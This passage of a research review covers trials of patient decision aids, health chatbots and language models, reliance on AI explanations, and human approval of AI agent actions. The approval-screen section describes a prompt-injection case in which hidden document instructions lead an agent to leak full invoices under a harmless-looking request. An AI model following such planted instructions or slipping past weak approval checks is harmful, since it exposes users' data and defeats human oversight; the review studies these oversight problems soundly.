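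There is also a circularity in the result for decision analysis, which the review acknowledges. The program recommends the option that fits a patient's ratings. If the researchers then judge her choice against those same ratings, it will count as congruent whenever she follows the recommendation. If 100 people moved the sliders at random and then did as the program recommended, all 100 choices would match their ratings, even though the ratings had nothing to do with what they cared about. A control group that thought hard but gave rough ratings might match only 70% of the time.

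Researchers could reduce this problem by measuring values separately from the exercise, with different questions and on a different day. They would still have to decide how to turn the answers into a predicted choice. In the lupus trial, changing the cut-off between "for" and "against" changed whether the result was statistically significant. Witteman and colleagues also warn that asking people about their values may affect what they choose. They advise against using the values part of the Decisional Conflict Scale as a substitute, because it measures only how clear people feel about their values.

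### Steering by a program and by a clinic

The main objection to decision analysis is that patients may not have stable weights to put into it. Many have never thought about how bad tiredness is compared with a stroke, so they make up a number when the program requires one. If a slightly different number would have reversed the advice, patients are being steered by a guess that is presented as their own preference.

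The evidence supports the first part of this objection. When researchers gave people different exercises about the same decision, what people said mattered most depended on the exercise. In a trial with men deciding about prostate screening, rating and ranking the outcomes made them give more importance to the chance of dying. A discrete choice experiment, in which men choose repeatedly between invented tests, slightly reduced the share who put that chance first. It also made men more likely to pick an unnamed test that resembled the PSA test. Neither exercise changed whether they intended to be screened. A program that used such answers to recommend an option could therefore give the same man different advice depending on how its designers asked the questions.

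The designers also choose which outcomes to include. A woman who wants to avoid another caesarean because she needs to lift her toddler may have nowhere to enter that reason, in which case it won't count in the calculation.

Defenders of decision analysis reply that patients who decide without it are steered too. *Decision making about mode of delivery among pregnant women* (2007) found that women with a previous caesarean don't usually have firm ideas about how to give birth next time. They look to medical staff for guidance, and some are unhappy to be responsible for the decision. According to Montgomery, obstetricians tend to focus on the risk that the womb will tear and on emergency caesareans, which may affect their advice. *The effect of the use of a decision aid with individual risk* (Vankan, Schoorel and colleagues, 2019) notes that rates of vaginal birth after a caesarean vary greatly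 around the world. Differences in women's values probably don't explain all of this variation.

Jack Dowie makes this argument more generally in a commentary printed with Montgomery and colleagues' blood pressure trial. He writes that critics should compare decision analysis with ordinary clinical judgment, which has many flaws, rather than with a perfect way of deciding. He also thinks patients who want an explicit calculation should be able to have one, whatever its average effect on a rating scale.

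This reply is a convincing defence of offering decision analysis, but it doesn't make the steering harmless. A woman can ask her midwife why she recommends a caesarean, but women in DiAMOND couldn't see the probabilities that produced their recommendation, so they had little basis for questioning it. A mistake in the decision tree would also affect every woman who used the program, whereas midwives make different mistakes. However, other experts can inspect and correct a tree, which is hard to do with a doctor's intuition. Stacey and Volk explain that concern about bias was one reason for the international standards for decision aids.

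A program could also show how easily its advice would change. The man with high blood pressure could see that his two totals are 19 and 20, and adjust his score for tiredness to find where they cross. He would then know that the calculation can't decide for him. This would be a real use of interactivity, but the trials described here tested programs that gave an answer, not ones designed to show how easily it could change.

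The steering may also be weaker than critics fear. Patients with high blood pressure don't appear to have followed their printouts, and the increase in vaginal births in DiAMOND could be due to chance. In both trials, patients still had to see a doctor or midwife before the decision was final.

### Why feeling surer isn't enough

A recommendation can lower decisional conflict without improving the decision, because it gives patients something to feel sure about. Suppose two men with the same values use the blood pressure program. Neither can rate tiredness precisely, so one marks it at 20 and the other at 30. They receive opposite advice, and both feel more certain. Their conflict scores improve equally, but at most one of them received the better advice.

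Some uncertainty is also warranted when a decision is close. If the totals for two options are 19 and 20, a man who remains torn understands his position better than one who is now certain. Dowie calls it "highly questionable" to assume that less conflict or uncertainty is necessarily good.

In these trials, feeling less conflicted did not always go along with making better choices. In the imagined colon cancer decisions, rating scales and lists of pros and cons made people feel less conflicted without bringing their choices closer to their values. According to Witteman and colleagues, pregnant women who did the exercise in a 710-person trial of prenatal testing knew more, made more informed choices and had fewer invasive tests, but their decisional conflict was no lower.

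Witteman and colleagues want trials to report how conflicted patients feel before deciding, what they decide, whether the decision fits their values, and whether they regret it after a long enough delay. In one trial in their review, an exercise reduced regret, but the difference appeared only a year after patients had acted on their decision, so a questionnaire given right after the recommendation would not have detected it.

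## Trials of conversational aids, from scripted chatbots to language models

Patients only answer questions in a values clarification exercise, but in a full conversation they can also ask them. This could help someone whose concern is missing from every menu, such as a woman who wants to be able to lift her toddler after giving birth. But a menu also shows patients what they could ask about, which an empty text box doesn't. A man could ask a chatbot ten sensible questions about the PSA test, get correct answers to all of them, and still not learn that overdiagnosis exists, which he would have learned from a good pamphlet.

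Experts can check a pamphlet before anyone reads it. They can also check a scripted chatbot, because its developers write all its questions and answers in advance. A language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text, instead composes a new reply to whatever the user types. Nobody checks these replies before the user reads them, so they may be wrong, and two people with the same problem can get different advice.

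### Scripted chatbots

During the COVID-19 pandemic, health agencies and companies published tools that told people with symptoms whether to seek care and whether to isolate. Most used similar, simple decision trees, which some presented as flowcharts and others as chatbots. For *Interactive Versus Static Decision Support Tools for COVID-19* (2022), Röbbelen, Schmieding and colleagues built a flowchart and a chatbot from the same official US guidelines. They randomized 196 American adults to the flowchart, the chatbot or no tool. Each person read descriptions of seven invented patients and made two decisions about each, one on medical care and one on contact with other people.

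| Average result | No tool | Flowchart | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, out of 14 | 10.17 | 11.45 | 11.71 |
| Certainty about the decisions (0–100) | 65.8 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| Mental effort (1–9) | 5.62 | 5.40 | 5.09 |
| Ease of use (1–5) | – | 4.26 | 4.47 |
| Usefulness (1–5) | – | 4.56 | 4.35 |
| Trust in the advice (1–7) | – | 6.08 | 5.83 |
| Intention to use it again (1–7) | – | 6.23 | 5.87 |

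Both tools clearly improved accuracy and certainty, but neither was clearly more accurate. The reported averages imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference from about 0.6 fewer correct decisions with the chatbot to 1.1 more. The tools differed significantly only in people's intention to use them again, which was higher for the flowchart (P = .05). Participants took 22 minutes on average to finish the survey, but Röbbelen and colleagues don't report times by group, so the trial doesn't show which tool was quicker.

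Anyone who used either tool correctly would have made all 14 decisions correctly, but users of each tool made more than two mistakes on average. They followed what they took to be the tool's advice in about 12.6 decisions, so at most 1.5 of these mistakes came from rejecting it. The others apparently came from misreading the patient's description or the tool itself, and asking one question at a time didn't prevent them.

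This chatbot looked like a conversation, but users pressed "yes" or "no" and couldn't ask questions. Röbbelen and colleagues suggest that a flowchart suits simple decisions because people can see all its logic, while step-by-step questions may work better for complex ones.

Genetic testing is more complex, and patients need to understand a test before they consent to it. In *Effect of a computer-based decision aid on knowledge, perceptions, and intentions*, Green, Peterson and colleagues (2004) randomized 211 women with a personal or family history of breast cancer to standard genetic counselling or to an interactive computer program followed by counselling. Among women at low risk of carrying a harmful mutation, the program increased knowledge more than counselling did. But the human counsellor was better at reducing anxiety and giving women an accurate idea of their risk. One possible reason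 is that a counsellor can notice and correct a woman's misjudgment of her own risk, while the program could only explain the subject.

Researchers have since scripted the counsellor's side of the conversation. The BRIDGE trial, reported in *Uptake of Cancer Genetic Services for Chatbot vs Standard-of-Care Delivery Models*, compared a chatbot with standard care in 3,073 patients whose family history made them eligible for a genetic evaluation. The chatbot's script followed the course of a standard counselling appointment, according to *Social vulnerability and genetic service utilization among unaffected BRIDGE trial patients*. The two groups had equivalent rates of pretest education and testing, though significantly more patients in standard care ordered a test. Few of the chatbot's users asked to see a counsellor.

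Patients received the chatbot as a link in an online message, and the trials of web-based aids found that many patients ignore such messages. *Bridging Technology and Pretest Genetic Services* describes a reminder after a week and up to two telephone calls to people who hadn't responded. The equivalence therefore applies to a chatbot combined with staff follow-up. It also concerns uptake of testing, which doesn't show that patients understood the test.

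A small pilot trial in *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education* did measure understanding. Decisional conflict, which reflects how unsure patients feel about a choice, was far lower in the chatbot group, averaging 33.4 out of 100 compared with 53.3 in the comparison group. But both groups scored similarly low on a knowledge test afterwards, averaging 4.0 out of 10 in the chatbot group and 3.9 in the comparison group. The researchers call the trial exploratory and underpowered, so both results could change in a larger one.

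### Language models with and without a user

The best evidence on how lay people fare with language models comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026). They randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to use one of three language models or whatever source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site, usually the National Health Service's, so the trial largely compares conversing with a language model to reading ordinary web pages.

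Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten medical scenarios. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, all released in the spring of 2024. Bean and colleagues collected their data from August to October 2024 and published in February 2026, when the models were nearly two years old. The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios without a user involved.

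| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named a relevant condition during a conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

People who used these models did far worse than the models alone. At most 34.5% of users in any group named a relevant condition in their final answer, and at most 44.2% chose the right level of care. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the language-model users, which implies that somewhat under half of the control group named one.

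The gap between 95% and 34.5% may exaggerate how much accuracy was lost when people used the models, because an answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, and a longer list is more likely to include one. The gap was smaller for choosing the right level of care. The models alone chose correctly only 56.3% of the time, so even a user who gave them every detail and followed every recommendation would often have been wrong.

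### What went wrong in the conversations

On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the whole scenario. Some of the information they needed did not reach them in the conversations. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely and found that 16 users began with only part of the relevant information, though seven of them mentioned further symptoms later. In one conversation about gallstones, the user never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which pointed to the diagnosis.

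In two other conversations, users described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which were signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues give this as an example of models responding inconsistently to similar messages. But only the user who got the right advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. The other got dangerous advice both because they left out this detail and because the model didn't ask about it, as a doctor probably would have.

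The second loss was larger. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, but at most 34.5% of final answers contained one, so about half the people who had seen a correct suggestion left it out. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so users were barely better at picking out the right conditions than if they had chosen at random from the models' suggestions.

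Participants had little basis for judging the model's advice. Two seem to have judged it as they would a person's, and one of them explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Several mostly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could tell them. Others did better, including one who reached the right answer after correcting a model that had misread the symptoms of a kidney stone.

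The models also made mistakes that no user could have prevented. In two cases, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more details. In two others, a model focused on a single term that was unimportant in the scenario, such as "Saudi Arabia". In another, a model recommended calling an incomplete American telephone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line.

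Simulated patients were a poor substitute for real users in finding such problems. When Bean and colleagues had one language model play the patient and another give advice, the simulated patients did better than real users, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and the scenarios they found hard were not the ones that people found hard. Scores on medical exam questions were no better as a guide, since a model could score more than 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. In a statement from the University of Oxford, Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, compares the tests that AI systems need to clinical trials of new drugs.

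Participants in this trial described symptoms they had read about. People who are actually ill might mention more, because pain is hard to forget, or less, because nobody has written out the relevant facts for them. The questions also had right answers, unlike the preference-sensitive decisions in most decision aid trials. The trial tested whether people can get a correct assessment from a conversation, which they would need for either kind of decision.

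### Chatbots compared with official leaflets

*Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model directly with fixed text. HPV is a virus that can cause cervical and throat cancer. The trial randomized 1,297 parents whose children had not had the vaccine, or might not have had it, to no message, official health information from their own country, or one of two versions of a chatbot. Parents spent at least three minutes with the text or the chatbot. Both chatbots ran on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was about five months old when the team first posted its results.

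One version used the model's usual style, with paragraphs and bullet points, and the other kept to three sentences per message. Both received each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each approach raised parents' stated likelihood of vaccinating compared with no message.

| | Straight afterwards | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
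| Official information | 0.53 (0.36 to 0.70) | Still higher | 0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |
| Chatbot, usual style | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Chatbot, short messages | 0.33 (0.17 to 0.49) | Still higher | No clear effect |

Personal replies from a chatbot were no more effective than about 600 words of good official text, and only the text's effect was still detectable after 45 days. None of the interventions increased the number of children whose parents reported a vaccination. Parents found the chatbot in its usual style more empathetic than the text and spent 69 seconds longer with it. But they wrote only 63 words on average, while that chatbot wrote about 820, so they spent most of the three-minute conversation reading.

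Dropout was also higher in the chatbot groups, where about 12% of the parents who opened the survey left without answering the main question, compared with 3% of those given official information. The researchers kept everyone in the analysis and estimated the missing answers, which limits bias from the dropout but can't rule it out.

Sehgal and colleagues instructed the chatbots to encourage vaccination, so the trial tested persuasion and neither version was a decision aid. A parent who understood the vaccine well and declined it would count as a failure. The outcomes were intentions and vaccinations, so we can't tell which group knew more or felt less conflicted. The trial does show that a conversation doesn't always influence people more than a page of text when the minimum time is the same for both.

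Chatbots did better in two other HPV vaccine trials that Sehgal and colleagues discuss, but under easier conditions. In an American trial, a chatbot based on GPT-4, a model from 2023, raised parents' intentions to vaccinate more than an official brochure did. But parents spent much longer with the chatbot, and the researchers measured intentions only in the same session. In a Chinese trial that randomized by school, parents who could use a chatbot for two weeks were much more likely to book or get the vaccine, but the comparison group received nothing, and a leaflet might have helped them too.

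Some of the same researchers studied bowel cancer screening, which is closer to the choices in earlier decision aid trials because people can pick between tests. In *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot made people more willing to do a stool test at home but not to have a colonoscopy, which is more invasive and harder to arrange.

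### Which failures better models may remove

Better models should make fewer outright mistakes, such as giving the wrong telephone number, but it is hard to judge how much these mistakes have already declined. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions, which recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could safely manage at home. But *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that such failures come partly from how researchers set up the test. Both papers concern written cases, so they don't show how often a real user would go wrong.

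Correct answers from the model would not have been enough for the people in Bean's trial to do well. If a newer model named a relevant condition in every conversation, but users still left it out of their own answers about half the time, about half of them would succeed. That is hardly more than in the control group, most of whom used a search engine. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but consider it unclear whether users will benefit.

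This calculation may be too pessimistic. Most of the conditions that the models named were wrong. If a model named one correct condition and explained why it fit, users would have much less to sort out, and more of them might get the right answer. But they would do so largely by trusting the model, and would have no better way to notice when it was wrong.

Missing details are a different problem, because a model can't use a symptom that nobody has mentioned unless it asks. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) at Google adapted Gemini 2.5 Flash into a chatbot that asks for missing details. They had 130 people discuss their own health questions with both the adapted and the original version, in random order.

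A specific question about the user's situation appeared in 8.0% of the original version's first replies and 87.7% of the adapted version's. People were more satisfied with the adapted version and found it more relevant to their circumstances, but they had no clear preference about which version to use in future. When they asked about the cause of symptoms, their conversations averaged 5.0 turns with the adapted version and 3.3 with the original.

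In an earlier stage of the same project, the chatbot put its questions inside or after long answers, and only one of ten participants answered them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical. Participants answered far more often once Sayres and colleagues placed the questions in a separate column. This supports asking questions as a remedy, but the evidence is incomplete. The team was testing its employer's product, the two versions differed in layout as well as behaviour, and nobody checked whether users' beliefs became more accurate. Sayres and colleagues also cite research in which simply instructing models to ask clarifying questions made their answers worse.

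Models may improve more slowly at asking questions than at answering them. *MentalHospital* (2026) tested 12 language models in simulated psychiatric interviews. The best models scored higher than human experts on the appropriateness of their treatment (3.48 against 2.96) but lower on how professionally they conducted the interview (3.72 against 4.25). Bean's results are a reason to distrust findings from simulated patients, but the pattern fits what happened to the user with the headache.

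A chatbot that asks good questions can find out that a man is 60 and worried about incontinence, but for a preference-sensitive decision he also needs the relevant facts. He may never ask about overdiagnosis, and a chatbot that answers only his questions won't mention it. Developers could require the chatbot to cover a fixed list of facts before he decides, much as Syrowatka and colleagues recommend for aids that let patients choose what to read. Researchers could then compare it with a booklet containing the same facts, using a knowledge test that includes facts patients never asked about.

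## Experiments in which non-experts judge AI advice with fixed or interactive explanations

In most of the patient trials, researchers assumed the aid was correct because experts had checked it, and they tested whether patients took in the information. In the experiments below, people judge the output of an AI system that is sometimes wrong. The researchers usually know the right answer, so they can score whether each person was right to accept the advice, which nobody can do when a man decides whether to have a PSA test.

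### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Suppose an AI system advises three people on the same 20 loan applications, and its advice is correct on 15 and wrong on five.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, who is cautious | 10 of 15 | 1 of 5 | 33% | 20% | 14 of 20 |
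| Ben, who is trusting | 14 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 7% | 100% | 14 of 20 |
| Carl, who accepts everything unread | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 0% | 100% | 15 of 20 |

Ana and Ben are equally accurate, but Ben never catches a mistake. Carl is more accurate than both without reading anything. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor test of an explanation. A good explanation makes people accept right advice more often than wrong advice, instead of persuading them to accept more of both.

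### Learning how an algorithm works

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested whether lay people could learn how an algorithm made university admissions decisions. They recruited 199 Americans online, most of whom knew little or nothing about algorithms. The algorithm sorted applicants into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept.

People with a static explanation could browse a fixed set of applicants and see the decision on each. People with an interactive one could change an applicant's details, such as a test score, and see whether the decision changed. Half of each group also saw a chart of how much each detail counted toward the decision. A control group saw only a list of the details. Everyone then took a 12-question quiz, in which the researchers hid the names of some details so that people couldn't guess the answers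 from common sense.

| Explanation | Quiz score (out of 12) | Self-rated understanding (1–7) | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of details only | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Static | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Static, with chart | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Interactive | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| Interactive, with chart | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 |

Making the explanation interactive added 1.8 correct answers without the chart and 1.5 with it. Cheng and colleagues give the gain as 2.06, but their regression appears to have counted the control group as static, which would inflate the figure. Even the smaller gain is about 13 points out of 100, slightly more than the average gain from having a patient decision aid at all. People with the interactive version also felt they understood more. The chart improved scores but did not make people feel they understood more. No explanation changed how much people trusted the algorithm.

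The quiz suited the interactive version because many questions were about what would happen if an applicant's details changed. Participants also seem to have had the tool available during the quiz, so some may have found answers by entering the changes. Nobody had to accept or reject a decision. A person can learn that high maths scores help applicants without knowing whether the algorithm is right about a particular applicant.

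### Deciding whether to follow the advice

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested decisions directly, with 1,296 people on each of three tasks. In two of the tasks, participants used a defendant's record to predict either whether the defendant would break the terms of release before trial or whether the defendant would offend again within two years. In the third, they guessed someone's profession from a short biography.

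The static explanation showed the AI's prediction and highlighted the facts behind it in colour. The interactive version also let people change a defendant's age or number of arrests, or delete words from a biography, to see whether the prediction changed. Each person judged 20 cases. Half differed from the cases the AI had learned from, for example by having younger defendants, so its predictions were less reliable.

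People made no more accurate decisions with interactive explanations than with static ones on any task, and they were no better at rejecting wrong predictions. On the pretrial task, people who had interactive help throughout accepted wrong predictions most often, though not significantly more than those with static help. But on both tasks about defendants, more people said the help was useful when it was interactive. People with interactive help also took longer, 12 minutes compared with seven, although the seven-minute figure includes people who had no help.

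On the pretrial task, people who used the interactive version were less likely to name previous convictions as important to their decision and more likely to name age. On the reoffending task, they named race and sex more often. Trying out a different age or race may have made those details seem more important than they were.

In pilot sessions with 15 people, some ignored the interactive controls and others played with them at length. One participant said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." The researchers then added a video and reminders, so missing instructions alone don't explain the lack of benefit in the main experiment.

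He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested whether a conversation guides people better than a set of controls, using 306 people and ten loan applications ("XAI" stands for explainable AI). Participants first judged each applicant without the AI, then saw its recommendation and could change their answer. One group saw only the recommendation. The other four could also get five kinds of explanation, such as the smallest change to the application that would reverse the advice. Each of these groups used a different interface: a dashboard with tabs, a scripted chatbot, a scripted chatbot that also asked them to compare the AI's reasons with their own, or a chatbot that ran on GPT-4 and took questions in their own words.

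| | No explanation | Dashboard | Scripted chatbot | Scripted, comparing reasons | GPT-4 chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Right advice accepted | 76% | 86% | 90% | 85% | 87% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 70% | 85% | 87% | 85% | 93% |
| Minutes for the whole study | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

The two middle rows were calculated from the published averages for accuracy and agreement, given that the AI was right on seven applications out of ten. People who had an explanation accepted more of both the right and the wrong advice. With the GPT-4 chatbot, they accepted wrong advice slightly more often than right advice. The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, and every group scored below the 70% that Carl would have got by accepting all the advice.

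In the study by He and colleagues, when a person's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, people kept their own answer 57% of the time without an explanation, 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the GPT-4 chatbot. These rates are based on only three wrong recommendations per person, but the difference between the dashboard and the GPT-4 chatbot was statistically significant.

According to the abstract, conversation improved understanding, but in the main test, people who used it did not differ significantly from dashboard users in how well they thought they understood the AI. He et al. also compared the facts each person considered most important with those the AI had relied on. By this measure, users of the GPT-4 chatbot understood the AI significantly less well than people with any other explanation. The researchers suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think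 they understand something in more detail than they do. Fluent answers may strengthen this illusion.

Because the dashboard was interactive too, this experiment doesn't show whether a fixed explanation would have been safer. The researchers added the GPT-4 group after registering their study plan, so that group's results are more tentative than the rest.

### Finding a mistake that is on the page

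Interactive explanations did better when people had everything they needed to check the AI's answer. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 people worked solutions to school maths problems and asked them whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. One group read ordinary text. The other three used interactive versions that presented the steps as highlighted text, simple program code or a diagram.

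| | Plain text | Highlighted text | Code | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors detected | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Seconds per answer | 64.7 | 60 | 60 | 57.9 |

People with the interactive versions found more errors and took slightly less time. But these versions also added colour and a summary of the problem, and one replaced the text with a picture. A fixed page with the same features might have worked as well, but the experiment did not test one. Errors were also far more common than they would be in ordinary use, because the solutions came from a set of 450 flawed and 50 correct ones. The experiment therefore gives little information about under-reliance, meaning the rejection of correct solutions.

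The maths task is also unusually easy to check, because a participant can redo a sum and know that the AI got it wrong. Even a careful reader can't confirm advice about a loan applicant, since income and credit history don't determine whether he will repay.

### Approving what an agent plans to do

As well as giving advice, an AI agent carries out tasks in other software, such as making a payment or booking a flight. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) randomized 248 people to different degrees of control over an agent that handled six everyday tasks in a simulation. Some could edit the agent's written plan before it started, some could approve or correct each action as it came up, and others could do both or neither. The table shows how often the task ended correctly.

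| Task | Neither | Approve actions | Edit plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades, flawed plan | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Change an alarm, correct plan | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan, correct plan but poor choices in carrying it out | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The plan for the currency trades put both trades into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it missed a trade. People who could edit the plan only had to split that step, which a tutorial had shown them how to do, but few managed to. Of the people who couldn't edit the plan, more than 80% said they trusted it, although it never worked. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

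Editing also did harm, because people who could change the plan for the alarm sometimes made a correct plan worse. Approving each action helped with the trip to Japan, where the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, but more than three-quarters of those tasks still ended with the wrong result.

People who took part in planning or execution worked harder and felt less confident, but they were no better at telling which plans or results to trust. Of the 124 people who could correct actions, 114 did so at least once, so simply clicking "proceed" doesn't explain the result. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was about two years old when the paper appeared. A newer agent would make fewer crude mistakes, but people may find the remaining ones harder to spot.

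The study by He and colleagues varied how much people could do, but not how the agent presented its plan. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) kept people's task the same and varied the information on the approval screen. Eighty unpaid volunteers each approved or refused 12 actions, half of which broke the user's instructions.

Some of these violations were invisible in the action itself. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a report, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks harmless, so the reviewer can see the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

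| Approval screen | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23 s |
| Details, instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 39 s |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33 s |

Over-reliance fell by more than half from the first screen to the last, while under-reliance rose by about six points. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last two screens contained the same facts, but the final one joined them into a single statement, for example that the attachment came from the full invoices. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 points lower on the final screen than on the one before it, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 higher, so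 organizing the facts may have helped or done nothing.

Each screen had only 20 users, and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance. Half the requests were unsafe, which probably kept people more alert than if only one in a thousand had been. The stated consequence was also always correct. Even under these conditions, people using the best screen approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions.

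A clearer screen can also increase confidence without improving judgment. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies of an agent that operates a computer, found that people missed small but important errors in the usual list of steps. With a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. People may also not notice when they check AI's work less carefully. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of everyday AI use, the 12 participants could describe doing this but didn't always recognize it as it happened.

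### Comparison with the patient trials

The table sets out whether people understood more, decided better or felt better informed in each experiment. The brackets give the comparison.

| Experiment | Understood more? | Decided better? | Felt better informed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues (interactive or static) | Yes | Not tested | Yes, slightly |
| Liu, Lai and Tan (interactive or static) | Not tested | No | Found the help more useful on two of three tasks |
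| He and colleagues, loans (chatbots or dashboard) | No, and less with GPT-4 | No | No clear difference |
| Zhou and colleagues (interactive or plain text) | Found the diagram clearest | Yes | Preferred the diagram |
| He and colleagues, plans (more or less control) | Not tested | Only on some tasks | No, less confident |
| Hossain and colleagues (consequence stated or log) | Possibly | Possibly | Not tested |
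| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (new or usual display) | Not tested | No, but faster | More confident |

The results agree with the patient trials in two main ways. First, how well informed people feel is a poor indicator of how well they decide. People liked the interactive explanations of defendants' records but did not make better predictions with them. Similarly, rating scales made people feel surer about an imagined cancer operation but did not bring their choices closer to their values. Second, relevant facts seem to matter more than how people explore them. The approval screens became more effective mainly as they gave people more of the information they needed, and the lupus tablet's advantage over the pamphlet may have had the same cause.

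The results conflict most clearly on knowledge. Websites about the PSA test taught men no more than paper did, whereas people who could adjust an applicant's details learned much more about the admissions algorithm. The most likely reason is that the two groups had to learn different kinds of things. A page can state the few fixed facts a man needs to know about the PSA test. It is harder to describe in writing how an algorithm responds to hundreds of possible applicants, but people can see this directly by trying out changes. The fill-in icon arrays fit this explanation, because people reproduced a number that was already on the page.

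The experiments also had different results for confidence. Patient decision aids usually make people feel less conflicted, but people who edited an agent's plan felt less sure of it. They may have felt more responsible for the result or noticed problems they couldn't fix. Their doubts were reasonable, since only about half of the tasks ended correctly.

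## What carries over from patients to people who approve AI actions

A shop owner uses an AI agent for her paperwork. It asks her to approve moving all 2,000 customer accounts to a new provider, which would save £60 a month. She is the principal, the person the agent acts for, but she isn't a programmer and can't work out for herself what the move would do to her customers' passwords, order histories and saved cards.

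The patient trials suggest that a person who approves AI actions will decide better with a page of relevant facts than without one, and that making the page interactive will add little if the facts stay the same. How far this holds depends on how her situation differs from a patient's.

A page of facts looks even more useful for her because patients without a decision aid often still get a consultation or some general information, while people who approve an agent's actions may get almost nothing. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes requests that consist only of "Allow this action?" and reports that most requests in commercial products show a raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files, and 31 of them involved requests that showed a command but not what it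 would do to the files.

### Probabilities that the agent estimates

The figures in a leaflet on the PSA test can come from a trial that followed men for 23 years. Nobody has run a trial of shops moving their accounts, so the agent has to estimate the chance that a customer loses her order history. This weakens the case for any format, because a clear page makes a bad estimate as easy to understand as a good one. A figure such as "about 1 in 100 accounts" also makes the estimate look like a measured rate.

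More capable agents won't necessarily make better estimates. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the tasks they can complete by how long those tasks take people, and published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the latest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

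AI systems did worse on tasks that needed judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Predicting how 2,000 customers will react to a new provider is more like those tasks than like writing a program that a computer can test.

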